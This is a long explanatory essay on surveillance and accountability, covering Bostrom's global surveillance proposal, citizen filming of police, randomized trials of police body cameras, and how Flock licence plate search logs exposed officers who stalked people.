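Bostrom chose the Orwellian name on purpose. He calculates that the system could cover the whole world for about US$140 per person per year, which is less than 1 per cent of global output. He admits that building it risks "turnkey totalitarianism", meaning that a later government could use the existing system to oppress people. As one safeguard, he suggests requiring several independent bodies to give permission before the system can operate, and showing each decision-maker only the information that person needs. He does not say whether the benefits would outweigh the dangers.

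In yass's version, everyone can watch everyone else. If somebody discovered an easy way to make a lethal virus, biotech workers could notice that a colleague was keeping copies of the method, seemed unusually moody or had gone to the laboratory at three in the morning. They might prevent a disaster even if every government had missed the danger. Citizens would see politicians and police officers just as clearly, so these officials should find it harder to turn the system against the public.

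yass writes that Bostrom does not discuss this possibility, but Bostrom comes close to it in a note. He imagines software sending an anonymised video to 100 randomly chosen citizens, and passing it to the authorities if at least ten of them want an investigation. Those citizens would judge a suspect but could not watch the freedom officers, and yass relies on public scrutiny of the officers to prevent tyranny.

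The claim about preventing catastrophe is weaker than the claim about tyranny. In the discussion below the essay, one commenter pointed out that people watch what interests them, which is often not what matters most, so a single plotter might escape notice for long enough to succeed. yass replied that mutual watching could be expected to be only "fairly reliable" and conceded that this is not good enough for such dangers, but saw no better alternative. Bostrom asks for much greater reliability, because with some weapons a single successful attack could kill billions.

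Openness could even help someone plotting an attack. In Bostrom's story, the physicist Leo Szilard discovers an easy way to make a nuclear bomb and cannot explain the danger to his colleagues without spreading the secret. If anyone can watch a biologist at work, a would-be murderer can learn the biologist's methods. An open society would therefore have to close its most dangerous laboratories to the public and delegate their inspection to chosen inspectors.

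### What could go wrong with a fully open society

Another commenter expected any real attempt to be "implemented exactly halfway". Ordinary people would become visible, while those at the top would keep their privacy on grounds such as national security and use the system against anyone who objected. yass answered that the essay does not propose a half-built scheme, and that people should undo such a scheme completely. But the people with the power to undo it would be those who had gained from stopping halfway. In the same reply, yass conceded that the idea might have to be abandoned if countries could not survive without secret services.

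Other participants thought the world was already halfway to a society in which everyone can watch everyone, since overseers see far more of citizens than citizens see of them. One concluded that supporters of transparency should put most of their effort into watching the powerful. Schneier could agree with that conclusion, which does not depend on whether a fully open society would be good.

Access to the same raw data would not make people equal either, because some can analyse it much better than others. A company or an agency with good software can find patterns in a million hours of video, far more than a citizen could ever watch. The essay concedes that people might still need to worry about large companies for this reason. Ball (2026), in *We're sleepwalking into an AI surveillance dystopia*, imagines federal agencies identifying who wrote anonymous posts about a protest by matching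 the posts with legally bought personal data. Anyone can read the posts, but few protesters could identify the agents in the same way. Another commenter asked how much watching the police helps "when they still have all the guns".

Citizens can also abuse what they see. One reply describes online mobs that attack people for failing to conform. Their members often act openly and under their own names, yet come to no harm because they are better organised than their targets. Anonymity is one of the few defences against such mobs. The essay's answer is that once everyone's oddities are visible, people will have to get used to them. Bethlem is a discouraging precedent, since its visitors saw a great deal of strange behaviour and many laughed at it.

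Some institutions, such as the secret ballot, work only because nobody can look. A further comment, drawing on an interview with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, describes what would happen if votes were on a permanent public record. Voters could prove how they voted, so others could pay them for voting one way or punish them for voting another. This matters for accountability because elections are one of the main ways for citizens to remove an overseer, and an official who could see each ballot would know which voters to threaten.

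Nobody has tested a fully transparent society. A commenter who suggested trying it first in a commune of volunteers was told of one private attempt, which was inconclusive. Even a successful commune would probably not share its recordings with outsiders, so it would show little about what it is like to be watched by hostile strangers.

### When footage of the police identifies the crowd

Citizens who film the police come closest to practising what Brin recommended, but they may also be helping the police to watch other citizens. IEEE Spectrum's *We Are Crowdsourcing the Panopticon* (2026) describes a man who films officers moving into a crowd and posts the video within minutes. Such footage can contradict the official account and lead to consequences for officials. But according to the article, the authorities routinely feed people's videos into their surveillance databases.

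A video that shows the public an officer hitting a protester may also show the faces of fifty bystanders, and an agency with facial recognition may be able to learn who was there. Schneier and Penney report that the US Department of Homeland Security is rapidly expanding its use of facial recognition and social media monitoring to keep track of people including protesters, journalists, and the legal observers who attend protests to watch the police. Innocent bystanders also have reason to worry, because the ACLU has counted more than a dozen wrongful arrests resulting from police reliance on facial recognition.

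Schneier's objection applies here in a new form, because the same video is more useful to the side with the database. People still have a reason to film, since without the video there may be no evidence against the officer. But it matters who receives the footage. Crespo's recording reached a court through his lawyers and exposed the detective without identifying any bystanders. Someone who films a protest could likewise give the video to a lawyer, or blur the other faces before posting it.

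## Body cameras on police officers

Citizens with phones can film the police only when they are present, but police departments can record most encounters by putting small cameras on their officers' uniforms. In 2014, a police officer in Ferguson, Missouri, shot and killed Michael Brown, an 18-year-old Black man, and witnesses contradicted the official account. Many American departments began using body cameras after that. The Justice Department provided more than $184 million for the cameras over the next decade, according to ProPublica. By 2016, four-fifths of departments with more than 500 officers had started using them.

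Supporters of body cameras expected officers and civilians to behave better when recorded, which researchers call a "civilizing effect". They also expected the footage to settle disputes about what happened. Bentham made a similar prediction about his prison keeper, but nobody could test it. Researchers can test the effects of cameras by giving them to some officers and not others.

### The Washington trial

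Yokum, Ravishankar and Coppock (2019), in *A randomized control trial evaluating the effects of police body-worn cameras*, randomly assigned 1,189 members of the Washington, DC police department to wear a camera and 1,035 to go without, and followed them for at least seven months. In most districts, they first paired officers with similar characteristics, such as sex, race, length of service and past use of force, then gave a camera to one officer in each pair.

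The department introduced cameras district by district, so the researchers compared outcomes over the 212 days after each district's start date and converted them to yearly rates. Their main analysis covers the 1,922 officers in the seven ordinary police districts. Data on use of force came from reports that department policy requires officers to file. Data on complaints came from the department and an independent complaints office. Two of the three researchers worked for the city government, but they published their analysis plan before seeing the results, and two groups of statisticians analyzed the data separately.

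The table shows the main results per 1,000 officers per year. The Lab @ DC's *Randomized Controlled Trial of the Metropolitan Police Department Body-Worn Camera Program*, the city's summary, gives the interval for all uses of force. The other intervals are calculated from the standard errors in the paper's *Supplementary Materials*.

| Outcome | Rate without cameras | Difference with cameras | 95% interval | Interval as a rough percentage |
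|---|---|---|---|---|
| All uses of force | 807 | +74 | −97 to +244 | −12% to +30% |
| Serious uses of force | 36 | +14 | −14 to +41 | −38% to +114% |
| All complaints | 280 | +57 | −24 to +138 | −9% to +49% |
| Complaints upheld | 39 | +17 | −11 to +45 | −28% to +116% |

Each interval shows the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well. All four include zero, so the researchers could not tell whether cameras made any difference, which is what they mean by "no detectable effect". They did not show that the effect is zero. The trial makes it unlikely that cameras cut total force by much more than 12 per cent, or complaints by much more than 9 per cent, but it does not rule out smaller reductions or a substantial increase.

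The trial provides much less evidence about serious force, which includes shootings, baton blows and neck restraints. These incidents were so rare that cameras could have prevented more than a third of them, or doubled them, without the researchers being able to tell. Yokum and colleagues write that their sample was large enough to detect small effects, which is fair for force as a whole but not for the kind of violence that led cities to buy cameras.

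Officers' own reports may also hide an effect, because an officer who knows that a recording exists might use less force but report more of it, and the two changes could cancel out. The researchers had foreseen this and thought that reports of serious force might fall while reports of minor force rose, but neither changed detectably. They also consider it implausible that cameras greatly reduced unreported force while leaving reported force almost unchanged. Complaints, which don't depend on officers' honesty, did not fall either.

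### Why the cameras may have changed so little

The simplest explanation is that people on the street forget about the camera or never notice it. *Is There a Civilizing Effect on Citizens?* offers some support. Its observers watched 166 police encounters in Tempe, Arizona, and found that civilians were not consistently aware of the camera. Officers presumably know they are wearing one, though they may get used to it.

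Yokum and colleagues also considered whether Washington is unusual. They found small, statistically insignificant effects in each of its seven police districts, even though use of force and complaints varied a lot between districts. But the districts all have the same police chief and rulebook, so this is weak evidence about other cities.

A more serious problem is that officers with and without cameras worked together. About a third of calls involved only officers with cameras, a third only officers without, and a third both. If a colleague's camera makes everyone at the scene more careful, both groups improve and a comparison between them understates the benefit. The researchers looked at whether force and complaints changed in either group when cameras arrived, and saw no change. This check is weaker than the main analysis. A later list of *Errata* notes that the published graphs are not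 based on a statistical test.

Elsewhere, cameras do seem to have affected the colleagues of officers who wore them. CrimeSolutions' *Body-worn Cameras* describes a randomised trial in which complaints fell among officers with cameras. They also fell among officers without cameras in the same districts, compared with officers in districts that had no cameras. The Washington study mainly compared officers in the same district, so it could have missed this kind of improvement.

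Phones and street cameras may already have been restraining Washington's officers. To test this, the researchers looked at force used at night, when fewer other cameras are likely to be recording, and again found that body cameras had no detectable effect.

Officers might also have failed to switch their cameras on, but those with cameras uploaded about 663 videos a year each, compared with 14 for the others. On 98 per cent of days in 2016, there was an average of at least one video for each call that should have produced one. However, a day with three videos of one call and none of another could still meet that average, and the unrecorded call might be the one where an officer hit someone.

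### Trials that found less force

Much of the early enthusiasm for body cameras came from a year-long trial in Rialto, a small city in California. The police chief, Tony Farrar, ran it with the criminologists Barak Ariel and Alex Sutherland, and they published the results in 2014. The 54 officers wore cameras on randomly chosen shifts. They used force 8 times on shifts with cameras and 17 times on shifts without. Complaints fell from 24 in the previous year to 3 during the trial.

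The changes are proportionally large, but the numbers are very small, and the fall in complaints comes from a comparison with an earlier year, not between randomly chosen groups. Rialto's officers also knew their own chief was studying them, which may have made being on camera feel more consequential to them than it did to officers in Washington.

A randomised trial by Barbosa and colleagues in the Brazilian state of Santa Catarina also found that cameras reduced force, handcuffing and arrests. The effect varied with officers' rank, and the researchers suggest that junior officers behaved better because they worried about their careers. If so, the cameras worked because someone with power over those officers might see the footage.

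Reviews that combine many studies find more modest effects. Lum and colleagues (2020), in *Body‐worn cameras' effects on police officers and citizen behavior*, combined 30 studies and estimated that cameras reduced complaints by 16.6 per cent (interval 0.7 to 30.0 per cent). It is unclear whether officers treated people better or people merely complained less. The estimated reduction in the use of force was 6.8 per cent, but the interval ran from a 19.5 per cent fall to a 7.9 per cent rise.

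A more recent review, by Jefferys, Crubaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Findings*, covers all kinds of American reforms aimed at reducing police use of force, and 10 of its 18 studies are about cameras. On average, force fell by 11 per cent and complaints by 18 per cent, but neither result was statistically significant. In two camera trials that used only officers who had volunteered, force and complaints together fell by 31 per cent. In studies of compulsory reforms, they fell by 8 per cent, which was not statistically significant.

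Volunteers may be more willing to use the cameras properly. Jefferys and colleagues also point out that both volunteer trials were among the earliest, when officers may have expected supervisors to examine the footage more closely than supervisors later managed to. The difference between volunteers and officers required to wear cameras was not statistically significant, so it could also be due to chance.

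### Switching the camera on, and watching the footage

A camera can restrain an officer only if it is recording, and officers usually control the switch. Ariel and colleagues compared ten trials by whether officers had followed the rules on recording. When officers switched the camera on at the start of an encounter and told the civilian about it, use of force fell by 37 per cent. When officers decided for themselves when to record, use of force rose by 71 per cent.

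These figures suggest that strict rules matter, but officers were not randomly assigned to follow them. An officer in a sudden struggle may have no time to start recording, in which case the violence explains the missing recording, rather than the reverse. Lum and colleagues also found signs that cameras reduce force more where departments tightly restrict officers' discretion.

Washington does not fit this pattern well. Its officers had to start recording as soon as they received a call or began any police action on their own initiative. They seem to have mostly obeyed, yet their use of force did not measurably fall. Yokum and colleagues leave the effect of discretion to future experiments.

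Even a complete recording does little to deter an officer who thinks nobody will watch it. *AI, body‐worn cameras, and a potential civilizing effect for officers*, a study of two Arizona police departments, notes that departments review only a fraction of their footage. Some departments have therefore bought software that can check all of it. Researchers have tested one such product, Truleo, which rates how professionally officers speak to people.

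In the Arizona study, officers randomly assigned to six months of AI review were more likely to receive high ratings for professionalism, but the difference was not statistically significant. Use of force fell significantly in one of the two departments. The combined results became less certain after the researchers corrected for having tested many outcomes.

Adams, McLean and Alpert ran two more randomised trials in large departments, reported in *Improving police behavior through artificial intelligence* (2026). In one department, which was under a consent decree (a reform agreement enforced by a court), AI review reduced substandard conduct. In the other, which had no outside oversight, it increased the number of highly professional encounters. Outside pressure may explain the difference, but two departments are too few to be sure.

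The ratings are also a questionable measure of good policing. According to NHPR's *Human reviewers can't keep up with police bodycam videos* (2024), Truleo gives officers points for explaining something in more than 25 words, and some officers told researchers that they were deliberately adapting to its scoring rules. A longer explanation may well be an improvement even if the officer gives it only to earn points. It is less clear that an officer who learns to talk politely will also use less force.

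AI review mainly helps a police chief supervise junior officers, much as Bentham's central lodge would have helped the head keeper supervise his staff. It does not let the public supervise the chief, and it can produce new information about civilians. The Arizona researchers planned to use Truleo's measures of the public's "gratitude, risk, and noncompliance" as well as its ratings of officers, according to Arnold Ventures, which funded the study.

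Outside inspectors can use similar software. In 2013 a federal court found New York's stop-and-frisk practices unconstitutional and later appointed a monitor to oversee reforms. As part of that process, researchers tested whether AI could find stops that officers had failed to document. The University of Michigan's *AI analysis of police body-camera footage raises Constitutional concerns, racial disparities* reports that reviewers could find over half of the undocumented stops known from manual audits by watching a quarter of the footage, selected by the software. A random quarter would contain only about a quarter of those stops, so the software roughly doubled what reviewers found for the same effort, though they could still miss nearly half.

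### Who decides what the public sees

The Washington trial tested recording rather than open inspection. Officers knew that a camera was running, but the public could not freely view the footage. In most American cities, the police keep the footage of their own conduct and decide whether to release it.

ProPublica examined all 101 known police killings in the United States in June 2022 and confirmed that body cameras had recorded 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or victims' families had released footage of 33. ProPublica requested the other 46 recordings. It received no reply or a refusal in 26 cases, free footage in 6, and a request from the police for a fee in 14. The fees ranged from $19 to nearly $16,000. A $16,000 fee would deter most newspapers, just as Bentham's planned entrance charge would have kept poor people out of his prison.

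A rule requiring police to release footage does not guarantee that they will. New York's police department is supposed to publish footage of serious incidents within 30 days. ProPublica counted 380 such incidents since the rule began, and found that the department had released footage of 64, only two of them on time. The department cited privacy, local laws and its own policies.

Police can also choose which parts of a recording to show. In Raleigh, North Carolina, they released an edited video to support their claim that Daniel Turcios had threatened them with a knife before they killed him. After public pressure they released the full recording, which an advocate for victims' families said showed something very different. State law requires a court order to release footage to the public. Without one, relatives have to ask to watch it at a police station, where the police can decide which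 parts they see.

A determined outsider can sometimes get past these obstacles. In Colorado, a lawyer from a press freedom group helped the news outlet Blue Surveillance obtain video of an officer holding a gun to an unarmed man's head (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Police bodycam footage in Colorado exposes ‘egregious’ misconduct*, 2026).

California requires police departments to release footage of serious incidents within 45 days, and Akron, Ohio, requires release within a week. After a fatal police shooting, officials in Madison, Wisconsin, have been considering a 15-day limit for releasing footage from the cameras they plan to buy, according to Police1's *Wis. city officials iron out bodycam implementation after fatal OIS* (2026). No trial appears to have tested whether requiring release makes officers use less force.

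Releasing footage may not be enough to get officers punished. In 2022 Akron published footage from eight officers after police shot Jayland Walker 46 times in under ten seconds. Protests followed, but a grand jury decided not to indict the officers. Footage can still lead to changes in policy. An advocate in Raleigh credits body camera video with helping to persuade the police there to ban no-knock warrants.

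There are good reasons not to publish all the footage. A camera on an officer's chest points at the civilian, so it mostly records the people the officer meets, unlike a log of the officer's database searches. Washington withholds recordings made inside homes or related to domestic violence, stalking and sexual assault. Publishing them all would let strangers watch people in distress, much as sightseers watched patients at Bethlem.

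Delegated inspection can avoid this if the inspectors do not have to ask the police for the footage. Chicago's civilian oversight board has direct access to footage and can publish it. According to The New York Times' *A Disappointing Policing Change* (2023), the board has cited videos in the firing of several officers.

Police, including officers from Burlington, Vermont, clashed with protesters during a federal immigration raid on 11 March 2026. Burlington's police commission had to wait for the body camera footage. NEPM's *Vermont law enforcement agencies have yet to release body camera footage* (2026) reports that the city refused journalists' requests for it, saying that release might prejudice a fair trial. A lawyer at the American Civil Liberties Union of Vermont objected that the police had not said whose trial they meant.

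The chair of the Burlington Police Commission believed the city charter entitled commissioners to see the recordings. They raised the matter with the police chief on 24 March, but the department withheld the footage until 20 April and gave no legal basis for the delay (Bradley, 2026, *Burlington Police Commission raises concerns about delay in releasing body camera video*). Another commissioner said they were still waiting for footage of a shooting from the previous September.

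## Search logs of licence plate cameras

A search log records which officer looked something up in a police database, when, and for what stated reason. It should therefore let outsiders check the police while learning less about everyone else than they would from body camera footage, which mostly shows civilians. Reporters, campaigners and victims have tried to check the police using American logs from licence plate cameras, mostly those of Flock Safety, a company founded in Atlanta in 2017.

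### How a passing car becomes a searchable record

Flock's cameras photograph every car that passes. Software reads the plate and identifies other features, such as the make, colour, roof rack and bumper stickers. A plate reader's record also includes the date and time, the camera's location and its identification number, according to the San Mateo County Civil Grand Jury. The system sends the record to an online database and checks it against lists of wanted vehicles. Flock deleted records after 30 days by default, until it announced a shorter period in August 2026.

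An officer can search for a full or partial plate number, or for a description of a vehicle. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026), which the public-interest law firm filed against San Jose, California, also describes a tool that maps everywhere cameras have recorded a car and another that finds cars that often travel together. The records don't usually include names, but an officer can get the owner's name by entering the plate number in another government database. Flock does not require a warrant for any of this.

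Police agencies can share their cameras with one another. The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026) reports that Flock has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, and that the cameras scan 20 billion plates a month.

Each search adds an entry to a log. The entry can include the officer's name, the plate or description, the reason, a case number, the time of the search, the period it covered and the number of camera networks it reached. An agency can export an "organization audit", which lists its own staff's searches, or a "network audit", which lists all searches of the agency's cameras. Some agencies have released these logs under public records laws, and a website called HaveIBeenFlocked collects them so people can check whether anyone has searched for their car.

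### A police chief in Braselton

Marci Bakely broke up with Michael Steffman, the police chief of Braselton, Georgia, in late 2023. According to The Washington Post, he kept texting her about where she had been. She put up cameras at home and had a mechanic check her car three times for trackers. In July 2024, when she pressed him to explain, he texted her that he had used a "Flock camera", and promised never to look again.

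In August 2025, Bakely asked a court for a protective order. The judge refused the same day, calling Steffman's past conduct "concerning" but finding no credible evidence of current stalking, WSB-TV (2025) reported. The judge suggested she go to the county sheriff, whose office asked the state to investigate. Flock then gave state investigators its log of Steffman's searches, a company spokesman told WSB-TV.

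The charges against Steffman included stalking, harassing communications, violating his oath and several counts of misusing plate readers (Georgia Bureau of Investigation, *GBI Arrests Braselton Police Chief for Harassment and Stalking*, 2025). He died in April 2026 before trial, so no court decided whether he was guilty.

Steffman's own text message first exposed his searches, and Bakely's complaint led to the investigation. She learned how many searches there were from the log, after hearing about HaveIBeenFlocked on the local news. The log listed hundreds of searches for her car over about 13 months, many between midnight and 4 a.m., and roughly 600 in total including those for her teenage daughter's car. The searches stopped in August 2025, so most of them must have come after he promised not to look again.

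The judge had wanted this kind of evidence, but Bakely could not get the records in time. The chief himself was in the best position to check Braselton's log. "Who do you turn the chief of police in to?" Bakely asked. Bentham's head keeper also had no supervisor inside the building.

### A detective in Macon County

On 16 October 2026, another agency gave the sheriff's office in rural Macon County, North Carolina, its first warning about Detective Jonathan Bean. *Two Macon deputies fired for misconduct* (Perri, 2026) reports that the office put him on leave immediately and fired him four days later, after its internal investigators concluded that he had misused the plate readers. A state investigation was still under way in November.

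The county's commissioners had already voted in July to remove its cameras. After several people asked for the search log, the sheriff's office put it online on 9 November. Carolina Public Press' *Tracking Flock use in a small county* (2026) reports that the log lists 13,698 searches since January 2024 and that Bean made 28 per cent of them.

The published log did not expose Bean, because the sheriff had fired him three weeks earlier. It showed how heavily he used the system, but that did not prove misuse, since only investigators and four patrol sergeants had access and a busy detective could have made many of the searches honestly. To identify the improper ones, a reader would need to know whose cars he looked up and which cases he was working on. The sheriff's office also redacted some of the reasons for searches.

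Record-keeping in the log improved. In 2024, most entries gave the reason as just "investigation", but only five did in 2026. An outsider still cannot tell whether the more specific reasons are true.

### Who notices misuse

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* examined dozens of stalking cases. Most came to light because victims complained, and internal investigations first uncovered only a few. Later in 2026, audits and reporters who studied the logs revealed more cases. The table gives examples, some of which are still allegations.

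| Place | Who noticed | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Victims who looked up their own plates | Nearly 180 searches for an officer's partner and the partner's ex |
| Pinellas County, Florida | Reporters at the news outlet TCPalm | About 300 searches for a woman a deputy wanted to date |
| Hall County, Georgia | The sheriff's internal auditors | Seven violations of policy |
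| Montgomery County, Ohio | The sheriff's office, in an audit | More than 1,000 searches by staff for people close to them |

The Milwaukee case is good evidence for open inspection. The log was public, the victims recognised something wrong, and the officer resigned. The victims had an advantage over any auditor because they knew that the officer was in a relationship with one of them. In Joplin, Missouri, an officer left the force after citizens reported patterns in published logs. *Sunlight for the Surveillers*, by Van Pelt, who writes for the site that published the logs, says that fourteen months of police oversight had missed these patterns.

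Internal checks depend on the people who run them. In Milwaukee, prosecutors charged an internal affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock. Their complaint accuses the detective of using the same system to watch someone.

Penalties also vary widely. A California jury convicted a former deputy of stalking and other crimes, including unauthorised access to data, and he received six years in prison. In Ohio's Montgomery County, a major who had searched for the plate of his foster daughter's car over 480 times lost ten days of holiday, according to WHIO-TV's *Sheriff’s office says former, 2 current employees misused Flock cameras* (2026). In Idaho, a former sheriff who had repeatedly searched for his wife's car said he had been testing the system's reliability. The attorney general did not charge him because misusing plate readers was not itself a crime there.

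### Why the counts do not give a rate of misuse

By August 2026, The Washington Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of misusing plate readers, 46 of them on Flock's system. In 26 cases, the alleged targets were wives, girlfriends, former partners, those partners' new partners, or women the officers wanted to meet.

Flock replies that such officers are a small share of its 140,000 active users. The 46 officers amount to about one user in 3,000, but they are only the ones who were caught and publicly accused. Nobody knows what share of offenders is caught. If it were one in ten, the true figure would be about one in 300.

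Michael Soyfer, a lawyer at the Institute for Justice, told Perri that the number of known cases of misuse rose from 19 at the start of 2026 to nearly 300 by late October. Most of the increase probably came from more people looking for misuse and reporting it, since misuse itself is unlikely to have grown fifteenfold in ten months.

The 279 entries in the Institute for Justice's *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) cover prying officers, innocent drivers whom police stopped because a camera misread a plate, and cameras that kept data longer than the law allowed. Some entries have very little detail. Little Rock, Arkansas, suspended three officers with pay in October 2026, but the database gives neither their names nor what they did.

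Georgia shows how much the counts depend on enforcement. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that 57 of the 170 incidents then in the database were in Georgia. That is a third of the total, in a state with about 3 per cent of the US population. Reason's *Georgia Has Arrested At Least 20 Officials* describes the resulting arrests.

Georgia is one of at least eight states that have made misuse of plate readers a crime, and several of its sheriffs have audited their own staff. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Barrow County investigator arrested over alleged Flock camera misuse* reports that one audit led to charges against an investigator. Georgia may have more officers who misuse the cameras or may be better at catching them.

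### How long it would take to read a log

The Institute for Justice argues that there are too many searches for anyone to check effectively. According to its complaint, officials searched San Jose's plate data nearly 2.5 million times between 1 July and 9 December 2025, or over 15,000 times a day. The complaint elsewhere describes this period as the last six months of 2025.

HaveIBeenFlocked's *Data update* (2026) summarises a fuller set of records, with about 2.78 million searches over the whole six months, or 15,100 a day. The earlier daily figure is therefore about right, but the earlier six-month total is too low.

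At one minute per entry, reading the 2.5 million searches would take about 42,000 hours. San Jose would need about 45 people reading full time to keep up over those 162 days. One minute might be enough to read an entry, but it is probably too little to compare it with a case file.

San Jose's officers made only 133,495 of those searches, or about 5 per cent. Reading those entries would take about 2,200 hours, a job for two or three people. Staff at other agencies made the rest, and San Jose cannot discipline them. The full 42,000 hours of reading would be far more manageable if every agency checked its own staff, but a chief like Steffman would then be reviewing his own searches.

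People can find a persistent stalker without reading every entry in the log. A computer can group the searches by officer and plate, then list every car that one officer looked up fifty times. The reporters in Florida noticed the deputy through unusual patterns of this kind. But this method would miss an officer who looked up a neighbour once, and repeated searches alone don't show whether an officer was obsessed with someone or working on a long investigation.

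Someone reading the logs has to judge the reasons for the searches, and officers often leave these vague. In Norfolk, Virginia, the three most common reasons, "cj", "stolen" and "inv", accounted for nearly a third of 230,000 searches. One officer repeatedly typed "la la la la" and, according to the Institute for Justice, nobody noticed. In Joplin, a campaign group found that 85 per cent of searches had a one-word reason and that fewer than 3 per cent were linked to a criminal case.

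A more specific reason can also be false. A Wisconsin officer labelled searches for his then girlfriend as "welfare" checks, according to a criminal complaint. An investigator's affidavit alleges that the officer was checking whether she had gone to an abortion clinic. He has pleaded not guilty to misconduct in public office.

### What the logs revealed about immigration searches

Logs have also exposed practices that involved many officers. The technology news site 404 Media analysed network audits and found more than 4,000 searches by local and state police that were made for federal agencies or had a possible immigration focus. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had no formal agreement with Flock, but ICE staff could get the information by asking a friendly police officer.

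California law bars agencies from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state, but California police reportedly searched San Jose's data on behalf of federal agencies in 20 cases. Over a dozen more log entries listed "ICE" or the initials of another immigration agency as the reason for the search. KTVU's *SFPD audit shows Flock cameras accessed on behalf of federal, out-of-state agencies* reports that San Francisco's police found similar searches in their own audit.

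Internal affairs units were unlikely to look for these searches, since many of the officers were presumably doing what their departments wanted. Public logs can therefore reveal a policy that an agency does not want to investigate. But reporters could identify the searches only because officers had typed their real reasons, and an officer who expects reporters to read the log can type a vague reason such as "investigation" instead.

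### Who controls the log

San Jose's police released a log of their own searches in December 2025, but HaveIBeenFlocked found that they had redacted every plate and every reason. They left the case numbers visible, but officers had entered one for only about a quarter of the searches. Without plates, nobody outside the department can see whether an officer repeatedly searched for the same car.

Flock has also removed information that police agencies used to receive. In an email quoted in HaveIBeenFlocked's *Flock Tells Customers to Disable Nationwide Lookup* (2026), the company told customers that network audits would no longer include licence plates, vehicle descriptions, officers' names or the reasons officers typed in their own words. A city that shares its cameras can therefore see that another agency searched them, but not which officer ran the search, for which car, or why.

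Flock said the change would protect officers and active investigations. Some police departments had released logs without redacting the plates, and 404 Media's *Police Unmask Millions of Surveillance Targets Because of Flock Redaction Error* reports that this revealed many active investigations. The data on the website HaveIBeenFlocked included 2.3 million plates, according to Straight Arrow News' *Flock threatens website hosting license plate data accidentally leaked by cops*. A suspect could use such a site to check whether the police were looking for him. Unredacted logs also show the public which drivers the police were interested in, and many of them will have done nothing wrong.

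HaveIBeenFlocked displays a code in place of each plate, so readers can spot repeated searches without learning whose car it was. This is a reasonable compromise for finding patterns, but anyone who already knows a plate number can still look it up. Such a lookup helped Bakely, and it would also help a suspect.

The logs may also be incomplete. Flock's spokesman told WSB-TV that the system permanently captures everything a user does. San Jose police exported their network audit for the same three weeks of August 2025 twice, in February and March 2026. When HaveIBeenFlocked compared the two copies, about 13 per cent of the entries in the earlier copy were missing from the later one, and a similar number of new entries had appeared.

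The site could not explain the changes. They were spread evenly across days and agencies, which makes it unlikely that somebody was hiding particular searches. But outsiders cannot rule this out, which a tamper-evident log would let them do.

### Logs and images

A search log raises different privacy problems from the pictures it refers to, because the log is mainly about the police and the pictures are about everyone who drives. In Norfolk, 176 cameras recorded one driver's car 526 times in about four months, according to ConsumerAffairs. If the public could search the pictures, people outside the police could also do what Steffman allegedly did.

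Under North Carolina law, plate data is confidential, but search logs are public records unless they relate to an active investigation. Macon County could therefore publish Bean's searches without publishing the movements of its 39,000 residents.

In Washington State, a Skagit County judge ruled in November 2025 that pictures from Flock cameras in Stanwood and Sedro-Woolley were public records, even though the company stored them. The ruling came close to creating David Brin's City Number Two, in which anyone can watch the street cameras. Both cities turned their cameras off rather than share the pictures, so public access ended this surveillance without exposing any misconduct.

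Logs can have a similar effect. In Pflugerville, Texas, a resident learned through a records request that hundreds of outside agencies had unauthorised access to the city's plate data, and officials then shut down the cameras and covered them. Capitola, California, stopped sharing data with more than 300 agencies in November 2025, according to Lookout Santa Cruz. Campaigners there had found Steffman's name among the people across the country who had searched the city's cameras.

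### Flock's defence and its new rules

Flock's chief executive, Garrett Langley, accepts that some officers will misuse the system, but argues that the log makes it possible to hold them accountable. He says the benefits are worth the risk because Flock helped with more than a million criminal investigations in 2025. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of Flock's investors, credits the company with exposing officers who would otherwise have escaped discipline. The log did provide evidence against Steffman and others, but Flock had also given them an easy way to track people.

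Until recently, Flock left most safeguards to its customers. Langley told *Forbes* in 2025 that it was not the company's job to "police the police". In April 2026 Flock introduced software that looks for suspicious searches, but only about one agency in four had turned it on by August. The software seems to catch some offenders. Flock said the police department in Albany, Georgia, fired five officers after the software flagged signs of misconduct.

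On 13 August 2026, about a week after The Washington Post's investigation appeared, Flock announced stricter rules, as Fortune (2026) reported. ConsumerAffairs lists the main changes:

- Officers must enter a case code and a type of offence for every search.
- Agencies must use the auditing software, which can lock out a user until an administrator has reviewed suspicious searches.
- Flock will generally delete plate records after seven days, unless police need them as evidence.
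- Agencies can choose which kinds of investigation outsiders may search their cameras for, and so can block immigration searches.

The Post had put its findings to Flock before publication, and Flock replied that new tools were coming soon. Cities and legislators were also putting more pressure on the company, so the newspaper doesn't deserve all the credit. But bad publicity evidently matters to a company that depends on contracts with local councils.

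The mandatory audits are probably the most useful change, because detecting misuse no longer depends on a victim noticing something. They would work less well against whoever runs the system. In Braselton, an administrator would have had to report the chief. In Ohio's Montgomery County, the sheriff's first Flock administrator admitted that he kept using the system for months after he retired.

Deleting records after seven days limits how far back an officer can look, but it would not have stopped Steffman, who sometimes searched for Bakely's car dozens of times a week.

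### The case for warrants

The Institute for Justice wants police to get a warrant before they search. Its lawyer Robert Frommer predicts in *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026) that abuses will continue without a warrant requirement. Soyfer told Reason that relying on audits is "a game of Whac-A-Mole" because audits find misuse only after it has happened. He also distrusts Flock's auditing software because outsiders know little about how it works and the police are Flock's customers.

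A warrant is a form of delegated inspection done before the search. To look up his former partner, Steffman would have had to invent a crime and describe it to a judge, and do so again for each new warrant. Few officers would take that risk out of jealousy. A warrant would also protect people who never learn that an officer searched for them, whereas a public log mainly helps those who think to check it.

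The main objection to requiring a warrant is delay. Christian Quinn, a former police commander in Virginia who now advises agencies and technology companies, told The Washington Post that police usually need plate information quickly, and that waiting for a warrant could slow their response to an active threat. This argument is strong in a kidnapping, although courts already let police act without a warrant in some emergencies. It is much weaker when police want to search someone's movements over the past month.

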